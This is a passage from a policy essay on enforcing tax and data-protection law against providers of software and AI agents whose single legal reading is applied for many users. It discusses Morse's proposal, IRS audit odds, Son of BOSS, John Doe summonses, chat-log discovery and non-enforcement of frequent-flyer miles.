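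The websites mainly had to move to a new version of the framework. IAB Europe released version 2.2 in May 2023 and gave participants until 20 November, almost 22 months after the authority's decision, to adopt it. Vendors could no longer rely on legitimate interest to personalise advertising or content. Plainer descriptions replaced the legal text, and the new rules made it easier for visitors to withdraw consent. Tweakers' *Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit keurt plan goed voor nieuw trackingcookiescherm* (2023) warned that websites that did not switch might risk a fine. A later version, with a deadline of 1 March 2026, dealt with cases where it was unclear whether the banner had disclosed a vendor to the visitor.

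After the 2025 ruling, IAB Europe's chief executive, Townsend Feehan, said that publishers and vendors on the current version did not need to change anything, according to AdExchanger's *The legality of RTB in Europe has been settled*. The ruling did not justify that much confidence, because the Market Court had considered only version 2.0. Freshfields noted at the time that no court had assessed whether version 2.2 fixed the faults.

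The court regarded the other participants, including the websites, as joint controllers in their own roles, and each remains responsible for how it uses data in the auctions. Freshfields thinks visitors could still bring civil claims against IAB Europe and participants, though they would have to prove damage and identify which of the many companies caused it.

### Morse's proposal

Susan Morse's "government-to-robot enforcement" would go much further than the Belgian authority did. The "robots" are programs that make legal decisions automatically, such as tax and timekeeping software. In practice, the maker of such a program is an intermediary between the user and the government, but its only legal relationship is usually a contract with the user. Morse imagines a law that would make the maker liable for the errors of all its users. She calls this a thought experiment and says she does not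 advocate it.

The maker would be strictly liable, so it would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. Its liability would cover contested legal positions as well as plain mistakes. Morse's example is an American rule that lets employers round working time to the nearest quarter of an hour if employees still receive proper pay for all the time they work. If an employer's policies prevent lateness but employees often arrive early, rounding always works against the employees. If 40 million workers each lost six minutes a day at $10 an hour, each would lose $200 over 200 working days, and together they would lose $8 billion.

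Nobody could be sure in advance that a court would reject the rounding. If a court did, Morse would still make the software company pay, because the company chose to round for all its users. She also thinks close questions most need a court's attention.

Users can also cause errors by entering false facts. The maker would still pay the government, but its contract with the user could let it recover the money. Morse would not fully excuse the maker, because a program's design affects what people enter. For example, a tax program that shows the refund growing as the user types encourages larger deductions.

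The maker would also pay a damages multiplier, which increases the penalty to cover users whose errors the government has not found. The idea comes from the economics of crime. Someone who cares only about money will obey a rule if *c* < *n* × *p*, where *c* is the cost of obeying, *n* is the penalty for breaking the rule and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. The multiplier is therefore 1/*p*. If the government catches one offender in 50, the penalty must be more than 50 times the cost of obeying.

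Charging one person 50 times over because other people went uncaught would be harsh, but a software company may have made the same error for all those people. In Morse's example of the uncounted breaks, which cost each employee $1,000 a year, the government would prove the error in one employee's records and multiply the $1,000 by the 10 million workers affected. The company would then owe $10 billion for each year of the error. Paying the government would not by itself compensate the workers, so such a law would also need a way to get the money to them.

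The government might not know how many users the error affected. It could estimate the number from its usual audit rate, multiplying the cases it finds by 100 if it examines one in 100, and let the company use its own records to prove a lower figure. The company could also limit the damages to regions where the courts had rejected its reading. If one provider had written the easement deeds described earlier, it might have had to pay for donors in Tennessee but not for those in Georgia.

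Because the company would pay, it would control the dispute, as an insurer often does, including whether to settle or appeal. The result would bind other users with the same error, such as everyone who used that year's version of a tax program. They could not argue the point again, but the government could not charge them again either. A British follower notice, by contrast, lets each person decide whether to continue the dispute.

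### The case for charging the provider

The main attraction of enforcing against the provider is lower cost, because the government would bring one case instead of thousands. It could also correct errors that it would never have found by checking users one at a time. The provider would have good reason to defend a sound position, whereas a user with $500 at stake rarely does. It would also have a clear right to do so, which the firms that prepared Employee Retention Credit claims could not establish.

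Morse's other main argument is that aggressive software would cost more. In her example, a tax program called TaxDragon takes aggressive positions and another called CleanTax takes cautious ones. TaxDragon would have to charge more to cover its greater liability, and customers could choose how much risk to pay for.

Suppose TaxDragon claims the $500 deduction, which has a 40% chance of rejection, and the tax authority examines one return in 100. Under ordinary enforcement, a user would repay an average of $2 (0.01 × 0.4 × $500), before interest and penalties. If TaxDragon had to pay for every user's error, its expected cost would be $200 per user, and it would need to raise its price by about that much. The user would still be $300 better off, the value of a 60% chance of lawfully saving $500. The higher price would remove the benefit of escaping an audit, but it would not stop the program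 from making a doubtful claim.

The price increase would not cover the cost of an adverse ruling, however. If a million users each paid an extra $200, the company would collect $200 million, but losing would cost it $500 million. Morse's proposal moves the correlated loss from the users to the provider without reducing it. She suggests that regulators might require companies to prove they could pay, and that an insurance market might develop.

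### Morse's objections

Morse worries that a software company facing heavy liability under the proposal may adopt whatever reading the government prefers, especially if it has little competition or its users cannot check the law themselves. She calls this "reverse capture" and expects that it could shift the law in the government's favour. Tax programs are already cautious, which suggests that this can happen without any new liability.

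People could also lose control of their own claims. After the government denied Edith Windsor a surviving spouse's exemption from estate tax, she challenged the federal law that excluded same-sex couples from its definition of marriage, and she won in the Supreme Court in 2013. Morse doubts that a tax software company would have fought such a case for its users, since the programs followed the federal definition and couples had trouble even filing as married. But she says couples might have chosen a company that deliberately took the opposite position and defended it for all of them.

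The first ruling on a question could also become too hard to change. Software companies would rewrite their programs to follow it, and users bound by the result could not raise new arguments. If one provider had controlled all the easement cases and given up after the Tax Court's 2020 ruling, the donors might never have won their later victories.

Finally, the proposal would not reach people who avoid such software. Wealthy taxpayers could use their own accountants, and an employer determined to underpay could pay workers in cash. Morse suggests increasing ordinary enforcement against these groups, but that would use up some of the money saved by dealing with providers.

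### How close the IAB Europe case came

The IAB Europe case had some features of Morse's proposal, but the authority never made the association pay for the websites' errors.

| Morse's proposal | IAB Europe |
|---|---|
| The provider is liable for its users' errors | Liable only for its own breaches concerning the TC String |
| Liability does not depend on fault | Fined despite real doubt about its role, but also for failures of care |
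| Damages cover all users with the same error | One fine of €250,000 |
| The provider controls its users' disputes | Controlled only its own defence |
| The result binds users | Websites can still face claims and regulators |

IAB Europe had to pay a fine even though its status as a controller was uncertain enough for the Market Court to consult the CJEU. That resembles strict liability for taking a contested legal position. But IAB Europe had also failed to assess the risks of its system, keep proper records or appoint a data protection officer, so the case does not show that a careful provider would have received the same fine.

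The fine was much smaller than it would have been with a multiplier. If 5,000 companies took part in the framework, it came to €50 for each of them, which would hardly change the price of a risky reading.

The authority came closest to Morse's idea when it ordered a central correction. IAB Europe could set one deadline for every participant, and regulators did not have to write to each website. But the order did not settle past liability, and the dispute over the action plan showed that a central correction can take a long time when the provider contests it.

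An AI agent's provider would often have more influence over its users' legal positions than IAB Europe had. IAB Europe wrote rules that other companies applied, whereas an AI provider runs the model that decides whether to claim a deduction. The provider might therefore find it harder to argue that someone else made the decision. However, the CJEU's test applies only to personal data and would not make a provider liable for a user's tax.

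Morse's multiplier would also be harder to apply to an AI agent than to a fixed program, because the agent may not give every user the same answer. If the agent claimed the $500 deduction for only 700,000 of the million users, multiplying one user's error by the full million would overcharge the provider by $150 million. The provider would need a record of the position the agent took on each return, and a court would need the same record to decide which users its ruling bound.

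## Whether a shared position is easier to detect

After an adverse ruling, a tax authority can collect from the other users only if it knows that people relied on the rejected reading and who they are. The man who sent the German font letters used one crawler to learn both, but a tax authority may audit one user without noticing that thousands of others made the same claim. It may also know about a claim for years without being able to identify the people who made it.

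### How likely an audit is to reveal the position

By the end of September 2025, the IRS had examined 0.36% of individual returns for the tax years 2015 to 2023, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. Auditors do not question every item on a return. If one audit in ten includes a challenge to the deduction in the worked example, each user has a 0.036% chance of being challenged on it, or about one in 2,800.

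Let *p* be that chance and *n* the number of users who claimed the deduction. The chance that the IRS challenges none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it challenges at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Users who claim the deduction | Chance of at least one challenge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036% |
| 100 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% |

Rounding the audit rate up to 0.4% would raise the figures for 1,000 and 10,000 users only slightly, to 33% and 98%. Income affects them more. For 2021, the IRS examined 6.6% of taxpayers with incomes of $10 million or more, but only about 0.16% of those with incomes between $100,000 and $200,000. At the 0.16% rate, the chance of at least one challenge is 15% for 1,000 users and 80% for 10,000.

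Audits have also become rarer. An earlier edition of the IRS's *Compliance presence* gave a rate of 0.60% for 2010 to 2018. The newer figure is lower, though it will rise somewhat as the IRS opens more audits of recent returns. Taxgirl (2026) reports that the IRS started about 307,000 audits of individuals in fiscal 2025, down from about 387,000 a year earlier.

Sharing a provider increases the chance of detection most when the position is unusual. In the worked example, 400,000 people would have claimed the deduction even with varied advisers, so an audit would almost certainly have reached one of them. If only one adviser in 1,000 would have claimed it, a million people with varied advisers would make 1,000 claims, with a 30% chance that the IRS would challenge at least one. If one provider's agent made the claim for all million people, a challenge would be practically certain.

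The formula assumes that the IRS's decision to audit and question one user is independent of its decisions about the others. That is doubtful, because the IRS selects returns partly by computer score, and similar returns get similar scores. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the scoring system flags the deduction, in which case the IRS audits 3.6% of the people who claimed it, and a 90% chance that the IRS audits none of them. Each user's overall chance of an audit is still 0.36%, but the chance of any challenge among 10,000 users falls from 97% to about 10%. If the IRS does challenge the deduction, it challenges about 36 users instead of three or four.

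The IRS may also challenge one return without discovering others that made the same claim. Only 2.5% of the taxpayers whose audits closed in fiscal 2025 disagreed with the examiner. Someone who owes $500 will probably just pay it, and the file may close before anyone at the IRS notices the other returns.

Officials may not need an audit to find out what position an AI agent takes. They could give it an invented taxpayer's facts and see what it claims. This could reveal how the agent treats a million people, whereas an official who posed as an accountant's client would learn about only one accountant. If the agent claims a deduction in 70% of runs, two attempts would have a 91% chance of revealing the position. If it does so in 1% of runs, officials would need about 230 attempts for a 90% chance. American prosecutors have already questioned a model in a simpler way. In *United States v. Heppner*,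 Judge Rakoff (2026) recounts that the government asked Anthropic's Claude whether it could give legal advice and relied on its answer in court.

### Son of BOSS and the client lists

The IRS's campaign against a tax shelter called Son of BOSS shows that the agency can discover an issue and still not know which taxpayers are involved. Law firms, accounting firms and investment banks developed and sold the shelter in the late 1990s and 2000, mainly to wealthy individuals.

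In a typical version, an investor might buy options for $10 million and sell nearly matching ones for $9.9 million, leaving only $100,000 at stake. The investor would then put both sets into a partnership and count the $10 million as the cost of the investment, but ignore the obligation from the options sold. On leaving the partnership, the investor would claim a loss of almost $10 million that had never happened.

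In August 2000, the IRS declared these transactions abusive in Notice 2000-44 and told promoters to keep lists of their investors. The IRS therefore understood the issue, but many investors had not disclosed their transactions. It spent years obtaining names by investigating the promoters, and the Justice Department went to court to enforce summonses for investor lists. When the IRS announced a settlement offer in May 2004, it had learned of at least 500 undisclosed transactions in the previous 90 days (IRS 2004).

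The offer gave investors until 21 June 2004 to concede all their claimed losses and pay the tax with interest. They also had to pay a penalty of 10% or 20% unless they had already disclosed the transaction, but they could deduct what they had paid the promoters. Anyone who refused faced the maximum penalty of 40% and could not use the IRS's internal appeals process, but could still go to court.

More than 1,500 taxpayers applied to settle by the deadline, according to the IRS's *Strong Response to “Son of Boss” Settlement Initiative* (2004). The IRS (2005) reported that 1,165 were taking part by March 2005 and had paid $3.2 billion in tax, interest and penalties. The typical payment was almost $1 million, and one taxpayer paid more than $100 million. By then the IRS had used promoters' disclosures and the lists to count just over 1,800 participants in the shelter, so about two-thirds had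 settled. Its commissioner, Mark Everson, said the agency knew who the rest were.

The IRS also shared its information with the states, and nine of them used it to disallow a combined $161 million in losses. A user whom one authority identifies may therefore also hear from another.

An AI provider could have a better client list than any of these promoters, including the date and facts of each claim. But Son of BOSS produced artificial losses, the IRS had little doubt that it would win, and each investor owed enough to justify a long fight over a list. By contrast, 1,165 of the users in the worked example, at $500 each, would owe less than $600,000 in tax in total.

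### The John Doe summons

An ordinary IRS summons concerns a taxpayer whom the IRS can name. A John Doe summons orders someone else, such as a bank, to hand over information about people whose names the IRS does not know. According to the IRS's *Special Procedures for John Doe Summonses* (2025), part of its staff manual, a federal district court must approve the summons first. The court hears only from the government, and the people concerned get no advance notice. The IRS must show that:

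- it is investigating a particular person or an ascertainable group, which generally means people who took part in the same specific transaction or activity;
- it has a reasonable basis for believing that they may have failed to comply with tax law;
- it cannot readily get the information elsewhere.

The request must also be narrowly tailored to the suspected failure. The manual says the IRS should already have found a specific compliance problem and may not go on a "fishing expedition". The IRS therefore can't use this summons to find out how an AI provider has been reading the law.

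The IRS has used these summonses on large online companies, seeking records from the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase in 2016 and Kraken in 2021. The first Coinbase request covered about 500,000 customers, according to Accounting Today's *Constitutional challenges erupt over IRS crypto summonses*. Such a broad request can include people who did nothing wrong. In an opinion published by FindLaw, one customer says he had correctly declared his bitcoin income.

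The IRS has also obtained a John Doe summons for JustAnswer, a website where people pay experts to answer questions. But it was looking for the experts, who might not have reported their earnings, and did not ask who had sought advice, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS gets John Doe summons for gig economy tax investigation*.

To find the users in the worked example, the IRS would probably have to define the group as people whose returns claimed the disputed deduction through the provider's agent. Everyone who had asked the agent about taxes would be too broad a group, since asking a question breaks no tax rule. The reasonable-basis test would be easier to meet after an adverse ruling, because before one the IRS would be relying on its own side of an open dispute. The request could still fail the last test, because the IRS already has the returns and can find the claims in its own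 database if the deduction has its own line on the form.

The IRS may be able to avoid these tests by investigating the provider itself. In *Tiffany Fine Arts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary summons can require a known taxpayer to identify others, as long as all the information sought is relevant to a legitimate investigation of that taxpayer. The manual gives the example of investors in a promoter's tax shelter. If an AI company counted as a tax return preparer, an investigation into whether it owed penalties might justify a request for its users' names.

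A provider that resists a John Doe summons may also prolong its users' exposure. If the dispute over its response lasts more than six months, the limitation period for the people the IRS wants to identify stops running until the dispute ends. A two-year dispute would therefore give the IRS 18 more months to reassess them. The provider would have to tell them about the suspension.

### Whether a summons could reach AI chat logs

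AI companies can keep chat records for a long time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. The sample excluded business and education accounts and companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. A tax company that builds its agent on someone else's model would often be in this last group, so the most useful records might be the tax company's own.

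OpenAI itself had proposed the sample of 20 million chat logs after the publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and it offered to remove personal details, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. It later objected to handing over the whole sample. On 5 January 2026, a federal judge upheld the order to produce it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs.

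These orders show that courts will make an AI company produce millions of chat records, but the 20 million conversations are anonymised. A sample like that could show that a model often gives a particular tax answer, but the IRS could not use it to identify who received that answer.

Users probably can't stop the government from reading their chats by claiming attorney-client privilege. In *Heppner*, decided in February 2026, the defendant had used Claude to prepare arguments about the criminal charges he expected. Judge Rakoff held that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company might disclose their data to government authorities. FBI agents had seized the documents from Heppner's home, so the ruling does not decide what the government can demand from Anthropic. Other courts may also disagree with it.

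A demand to the provider raises questions under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute that generally prevents covered companies from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications. The Act has exceptions for law enforcement and treats contents differently from other customer records. Stanford CIS (2026) describes a federal agent's affidavit that appears to treat ChatGPT prompts and responses as protected contents. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel of lawyers who agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

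It is also disputed whether the Constitution requires the government to get a warrant for chat logs. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches for information they share with a company. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to months of phone location records, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains. The digital rights group EFF argues that chat logs likewise require a warrant. A John Doe summons is not a warrant. The Perkins Coie panel thought users might have a weaker claim if an AI agent passes their data among several companies.

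The government can already use a prompt to find the person who wrote it. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that required OpenAI to identify an unknown user from their prompts. Finding everyone who received a particular tax answer would be a similar search, but the IRS would be making a civil request covering many people.

No court appears to have decided whether a John Doe summons can reach AI chat logs. The IRS would probably have a better chance if it asked only for the names of people whose returns included a specified claim, because a list of filed returns looks more like an ordinary business record than a conversation does. But the provider might have to search users' conversations to compile the list, and users could argue that the search reveals what the conversations contain. The IRS would also get little from a provider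 that had deleted the logs or never recorded which reading of the law its agent applied.

### How a common position can blend in

A position that many people take can also be harder to detect than an unusual one. Tax authorities can't examine every return closely, so they often look for returns that differ from those of similar taxpayers. If nearly everyone in a group makes the same doubtful claim, it won't make any of their returns stand out from the others.

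*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Tax Authority Auditing* (Byrnes, 2026) describes how the IRS uses AI to select returns for review. Its Line Anomaly Recommender estimates how the lines on a corporate tax return normally relate to each other and assigns risk to returns that depart from the pattern. Another model looks for outliers among large partnerships. The IRS also uses AI-related models to help classify individual returns, and its staff review what the models select.

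Suppose the people in one occupation claim an average of $3,000 for work expenses, with a standard deviation of $400, and a new reading of the law adds $1,000 to a claim. As more people adopt that reading, the average rises, and claims also vary more until half the people have adopted it. Someone whose claim rises from $3,000 to $4,000 therefore stands out less as more people adopt the reading.

| Share of the group using the new reading | Average claim | Standard deviations above average for a $4,000 claim |
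|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3,010 | 2.4 |
| 10% | $3,100 | 1.8 |
| 50% | $3,500 | 0.8 |
| 90% | $3,900 | 0.2 |

If the system flags claims more than two standard deviations above average, it catches the $4,000 claim in the first case but misses it in the others. When 90% of the group use the new reading, the unusual claims are those still at $3,000, which a tax authority has little reason to audit.

Models trained on earlier audits have a different weakness. They give high scores to returns that resemble those on which past audits recovered money. If no auditor has questioned the new reading, the model has no examples to learn from. But once a few audits succeed, the same model may raise the scores of everyone who made the claim.

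Other tax authorities use much of their AI to find false or missing facts. Spain compares property records and rental advertisements with tax returns, Greece has searched satellite images for undeclared swimming pools, and China and Brazil analyse electronic invoices for signs of fraud. These checks would not necessarily catch someone who truthfully reports buying a computer and deducts it under a doubtful reading of the law. The IRS's largest matching programme, which closed 987,460 cases in fiscal 2025, has the same limit. It compares returns with reports from employers, banks and others, and those reports often don't show whether an expense is deductible.

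Human reviewers may not help much either. An examiner who sees the same deduction on hundreds of returns could reasonably assume that the IRS accepts it.

It is hard to tell how strong this effect is in practice. According to Byrnes, the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS could not yet adequately show that some of its AI models outperform its earlier methods. There appears to be no public test of how well such models detect a legal position that many taxpayers share.

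### When sharing exposes users and when it hides them

An audit is more likely to reveal a position when more people take it, but how well they blend in depends on their share of the group the tax authority compares them with. A million users would account for less than 1% of the roughly 161 million individual returns for 2023. If they were spread evenly across the population, the authority would be very likely to discover the position, but there would be too few of them to change what looks normal. They would blend in much better if most of them worked in one occupation and made up most of its workers.

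Anomaly detection can compare taxpayers with their own earlier returns as well as with their peers. If a model update adds the same deduction to a million returns in one spring, the change could stand out that year, even if the resulting claims look normal a few years later. A provider that gains users slowly may therefore go unnoticed for longer than one that changes its agent's reading of the law all at once. The IRS generally has only three years to reassess a return, so users whose claims go unnoticed for that long usually keep the money.

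The IRS selects some returns for audit at random. A shared position is harder to hide from these audits because selection does not depend on a return looking unusual, so the position's popularity does not protect it. Suppose the IRS randomly selects 5,000 individual returns and its auditors question the deduction in one of every ten returns that contain it. If a million users claim the deduction, the chance that at least one auditor questions it is about 96%.

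Once the IRS discovers the issue, how a return reports the claim may matter more than how many people made it. If the deduction has its own line, the IRS could sort the claims by risk, as it did with Employee Retention Credit claims. If the deduction is part of a larger total for business expenses, the IRS may need the provider's records to tell who claimed it.

Sharing a position can greatly increase a user's risk of a challenge, even though the user's own chance of an audit stays the same. A person who makes an unusual claim alone has a 0.036% chance of a challenge. If 10,000 people make the claim and audits are independent, the IRS has a 97% chance of discovering the issue. If that discovery then leads the IRS to only one in 20 of them, each person's risk of a challenge rises to nearly 5%.

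## When authorities do not pursue everyone

An adverse ruling makes everyone who took the rejected position liable in principle, but authorities sometimes decide not to collect. For decades, American employees have kept frequent-flyer miles from business trips without paying tax on them, although the IRS has concluded more than once that the miles are taxable.

### Frequent-flyer miles

An employee flies to a meeting on a ticket the employer bought, keeps the miles and later spends them on a holiday flight. Under American tax law, a benefit from an employer is income unless the tax code excludes it, and the code has no specific exclusion for miles. An employee taxed at 22% would owe $88 on a free flight worth $400.

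Airlines have run frequent-flyer programmes since 1981. According to Johnston's *Frequent-flier mileage awards*, the IRS formally stated its view of the miles in a 1993 ruling for one airline. It treated miles from trips that people paid for themselves as a discount, but miles from business trips as taxable if employees kept them for personal use. The airline couldn't tell the two kinds apart, so the IRS did not make it report any miles, and did not try to collect the tax.

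Two years later the IRS went much further when it audited a company that refused to change its written policy of letting employees keep their miles. Employers can reimburse travel costs tax-free if employees document their expenses and return any excess. The IRS ruled that the company's arrangement did not meet these conditions, which made the reimbursed airfares taxable as well as the miles. An employee with $10,000 of flights and miles worth $300 would have had $10,300 of extra income, before any deduction. Johnston writes that the ruling surprised even the IRS's top administrators. Tievsky writes in *"Sale" of frequent-flyer miles results in taxable income* that the agency appeared to back away after businesses objected.

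In an August letter, the IRS (2001) told a taxpayer that people should report income when they take a personal trip with miles from employer-paid travel. The letter also shows why few people would report it. Blackout dates and limited seats make a free flight worth less than the published fare, and many of these flights are worth less than the $600 at which a business might have to report a payment.

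Six months later, in *Service Won't Require Inclusion of Frequent Flyer Miles in Income* (2002), better known as Announcement 2002-18, the IRS promised not to claim that anyone had underpaid tax because of miles from business travel. It added that any future guidance would not apply retroactively. The promise does not cover miles that people convert to cash, travel benefits that an employer gives as pay, or tax avoidance.

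Accounting Today's *Trial Balloons and Airplanes* attributed the announcement to the reaction the 2001 letter had provoked. Officials gave the more practical reason that the miles would be hard to value and business miles hard to separate from personal ones, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *IRS clears frequent-flier miles from taxes*. The policy apparently remains unchanged, according to Thomson Reuters.

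Frequent-flyer miles are an imperfect guide to what happens after an adverse ruling, because no court had held that ordinary miles were taxable. The IRS also had no figures to work from, whereas a taxpayer who claims a doubtful deduction reports its dollar amount on the return.

### Rewards that reached the courts

The courts have considered a few less ordinary rewards. The first case concerned Philip Charley, who ran a testing laboratory. When he flew to inspect machinery, the laboratory paid for a first-class ticket, but he had the travel agent book coach and credit the difference in price to his own account, and he used his miles to upgrade. He collected $3,149.93 this way in 1988.

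O'Scannlain (1996), in *Philip J. Charley; Katherine T. Charley v. Commissioner Internal Revenue Service*, held for the Ninth Circuit that the money was taxable because either the employer had paid Charley extra or he had sold miles that had cost him nothing. The court expressly did not decide whether miles themselves are income. It also cancelled a $44 negligence penalty, partly because the government had conceded that the tax treatment of these programmes was "still under consideration". An authority that leaves a question open for years may therefore find it harder to penalise people who answered it wrongly.

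In *Shankar* (2014), a Citibank customer had redeemed 50,000 points for an airline ticket worth $668, according to Tax Notes' *IRA Contribution Deduction Denied, Ticket Value Included in Income*. The bank reported the ticket to the IRS as income. The Tax Court agreed that it was taxable, because the points resembled interest on his deposit, according to The Tax Adviser. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Taxation of Frequent Flyer Miles* explains that Announcement 2002-18 did not help him because the points were a reward for opening a bank account.

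The largest sums were in the case of the Anikeevs, who used a cash-rewards credit card to buy large numbers of gift cards. Goeke (2021), in *Konstantin Anikeev and Nadezhda Anikeev v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, records that the IRS sought $103,773 in tax for two years. The couple owed no tax on most of their rewards, because a long-standing IRS policy treats a reward for buying something as a discount on the price. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Escapes Paying Tax on Nearly $300,000 of Credit Card Rewards* explains that paying less for something is not income. According to The Tax Adviser, the court held that the rewards for buying money orders and directly reloading debit cards were taxable.

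The value of the benefit was easy to establish in *Charley* and *Shankar*, because Charley had received a sum of money and Citibank had reported the price of the ticket. There is usually no comparable record when an employee uses miles earned on business trips for a holiday.

### How the law drifts

Morse uses frequent-flyer miles to illustrate what she calls law creep. If an authority rarely challenges a doubtful reading, more people adopt it, and eventually a challenge becomes politically impossible. The 2002 announcement was about travel, but she observes that employees now treat every kind of loyalty point from work purchases as tax-free, including points from shops and credit cards. She doubts the government would be willing to object now.

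In *Custom and the Rule of Law*, Zelenak (2012) calls such practices "customary deviations" from the tax code. He finds that they go back to the early years of the income tax and always favour the taxpayer. They survive because the people who benefit have no reason to sue, and other taxpayers have no right to bring a case about someone else's tax.

He objects to how the IRS reached the result, whether or not taxing miles is a good idea. An article on OUPblog makes the same point and adds that Canada and Australia also collect virtually no tax on miles. The article recommends workable rules for valuing and reporting miles or, failing that, a statutory exemption from Congress, so that the IRS no longer ignores the law. Congress has intervened before. According to the Tax Foundation, it confirmed in 1984 that fringe benefits were taxable, with a few exceptions, after many had gone untaxed for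 years.

In the IRS's defence, no tax authority can enforce everything. According to a Jotwell review of Zelenak's essay, the agency decides every day not to enforce some part of the law. When it announces such a decision, everybody at least knows what it won't enforce.

An AI agent could greatly speed up law creep. Employees took about two decades to get used to untaxed frequent-flyer miles, but one provider could put the same doubtful claim on a million tax returns in its first filing season, before any official had considered it.

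### Applying a ruling only to the future

Court rulings usually apply to past conduct, as *Rivers* and *Harper* established. But the U.S. tax code allows the Treasury to limit the retroactive effect of rulings on tax law, expressly including court decisions. If a court rejected the deduction in the worked example, the IRS could therefore announce that it would apply the decision only to later tax years.

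Users generally can't insist on this leniency. The IRS may correct its own mistakes of law retroactively, and it has even less reason to spare people who relied on a provider's reading that it never endorsed. The 2002 announcement on frequent flyer miles offers stronger protection because the IRS promised in advance that any change would apply only to the future. If it decided to tax miles next year, employees could cite that promise.

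British law gives taxpayers some protection that doesn't depend on HMRC's discretion. After the normal period for checking a return, HMRC has a power to reassess when it discovers an error, but it generally can't use that power if the return followed "the practice generally prevailing" when the taxpayer made it. The courts have looked for a settled practice that HMRC and tax advisers both accepted. A reading of the law would not qualify just because a million people shared it through one AI agent.

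### The years that are already closed

The IRS normally has three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax, and a return filed early counts as filed on the due date. The period is six years if the taxpayer omitted income worth more than 25% of the gross income stated on the return. There is no time limit for fraud or if the taxpayer never filed a return. A wrongly claimed deduction isn't omitted income, so the three-year period would normally apply to the users in the worked example.

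Some investors in Son of BOSS, the tax shelter that produced artificial losses, benefited from the difference between omitted income and other errors. In *Home Concrete* (2012), the Supreme Court held that overstating what an asset had cost did not count as omitting income, so the IRS had missed its three-year deadline. Congress changed the rule in 2015, but the IRS could not reopen years that had already closed.

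In Britain, HMRC usually has 12 months after receiving a return to open an enquiry. After that it needs a discovery assessment, which it must ordinarily make within four years of the end of the tax year. The limit is six years if the taxpayer was careless and 20 if the error was deliberate, with a separate 12-year limit for some offshore matters. Even within four years, HMRC must generally show that the taxpayer was at least careless, or that the information it had would not have revealed the underpayment to an officer.

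Carelessness by someone acting on the taxpayer's behalf also extends HMRC's time limit. If an AI provider counted as acting on its users' behalf, one careless reading of the law could give HMRC two more years to pursue all of them.

Suppose a million people have claimed the deduction every year since year one, and a court rejects it on 1 October of year five. The table covers the case where everyone files at the deadline and the British users were not careless. The British tax year runs from April to April, so British year one ends in April of year two.

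| Year of the claim | American return | British return |
|---|---|---|
| One | Closed since April of year five | Discovery assessment only, until April of year six |
| Two | Open until April of year six | Discovery assessment only, until April of year seven |
| Three | Open until April of year seven | Enquiry possible until January of year six |
| Four | Open until April of year eight | Not yet due |
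| Five | Not yet due | Tax year still running |

Each American user has saved a total of $2,000 on four returns, but the IRS can now recover only $1,500 of it. Across all one million users, the IRS can still recover $1.5 billion of the $2 billion saved. It has about six months left to act on the second year's returns. If it needs until the following May to find the users, it will lose the chance to recover another $500 million. It can ask users to extend the deadline, but each of them has to agree.

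A long court case therefore tends to reduce what each user owes for the past, unless the authority preserves its right to collect while it waits. HMRC did this with the British loan schemes by opening enquiries.

### Sending a million notices

Morse notes that under existing law, a decision about one person's tax does not settle anyone else's. If a user does not agree to pay, the IRS must send a formal notice and give the user 90 days to ask the Tax Court for review before it can assess the tax. In Britain, each person can appeal against an assessment. Most cases would be hopeless after a clear ruling, but some users will have different facts or a new argument.

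The enforcement workload depends on how much a computer can do. If an examiner spent three hours on each of a million users, the work would take about 1,700 full-time employees a year. Those examiners could probably collect more by auditing large businesses. If a computer could identify the claims and send letters at $10 each, the cost would be $10 million, compared with $1.5 billion in tax. The IRS already closes nearly a million computer-matched cases a year, so the number of letters alone would not stop it.

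Disputes could be a bigger obstacle. If 2.5% of users disagreed with the IRS, as in recent audits, there would be 25,000 disputes, roughly 30 times the Tax Court's backlog of easement cases in 2024. The IRS could reduce the number by offering to waive penalties for anyone who paid promptly.

Enforcement against large numbers of people is also unpopular. The IRS backed down on taxing frequent-flyer miles, where each person owed little and many were ordinary employees who had done nothing unusual. It had more reason to pursue investors in the Son of BOSS tax shelter, who each owed far more and had the sympathy of few voters. Enforcement took little effort with the Employee Retention Credit, because the IRS could refuse unpaid claims by computer.

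Parliament introduced the British loan charge to recover lost revenue, including from tax years that were already closed. The government later softened the charge because of the hardship it caused.

The million users fall between these examples. Each owes little, as with miles, but a court has ruled against their position and the total is large. If the IRS can identify the claims from the returns, it seems most likely to send automated notices for the open years. Otherwise it may well settle for correcting future returns.

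### People who took the position alone

Suppose a million users claimed a tax deduction based on one AI provider's reading of the law, and the IRS drops their cases because there are too many to pursue. Another 300 people claimed the same deduction on the advice of their own accountants. The IRS has already audited some of these people and makes them pay, although they had the same legal argument as the provider's users and may have taken more care over it.

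The IRS could avoid this by forgiving everyone who took the position, whoever advised them. Announcement 2002-18 worked this way because it applied to any taxpayer with miles from business travel. A private settlement between the IRS and one provider would not work this way, and neither would a quiet decision to stop sending notices. At $500 each, the 300 people owe $150,000 for one year, which is 0.03% of what the provider's users owe.

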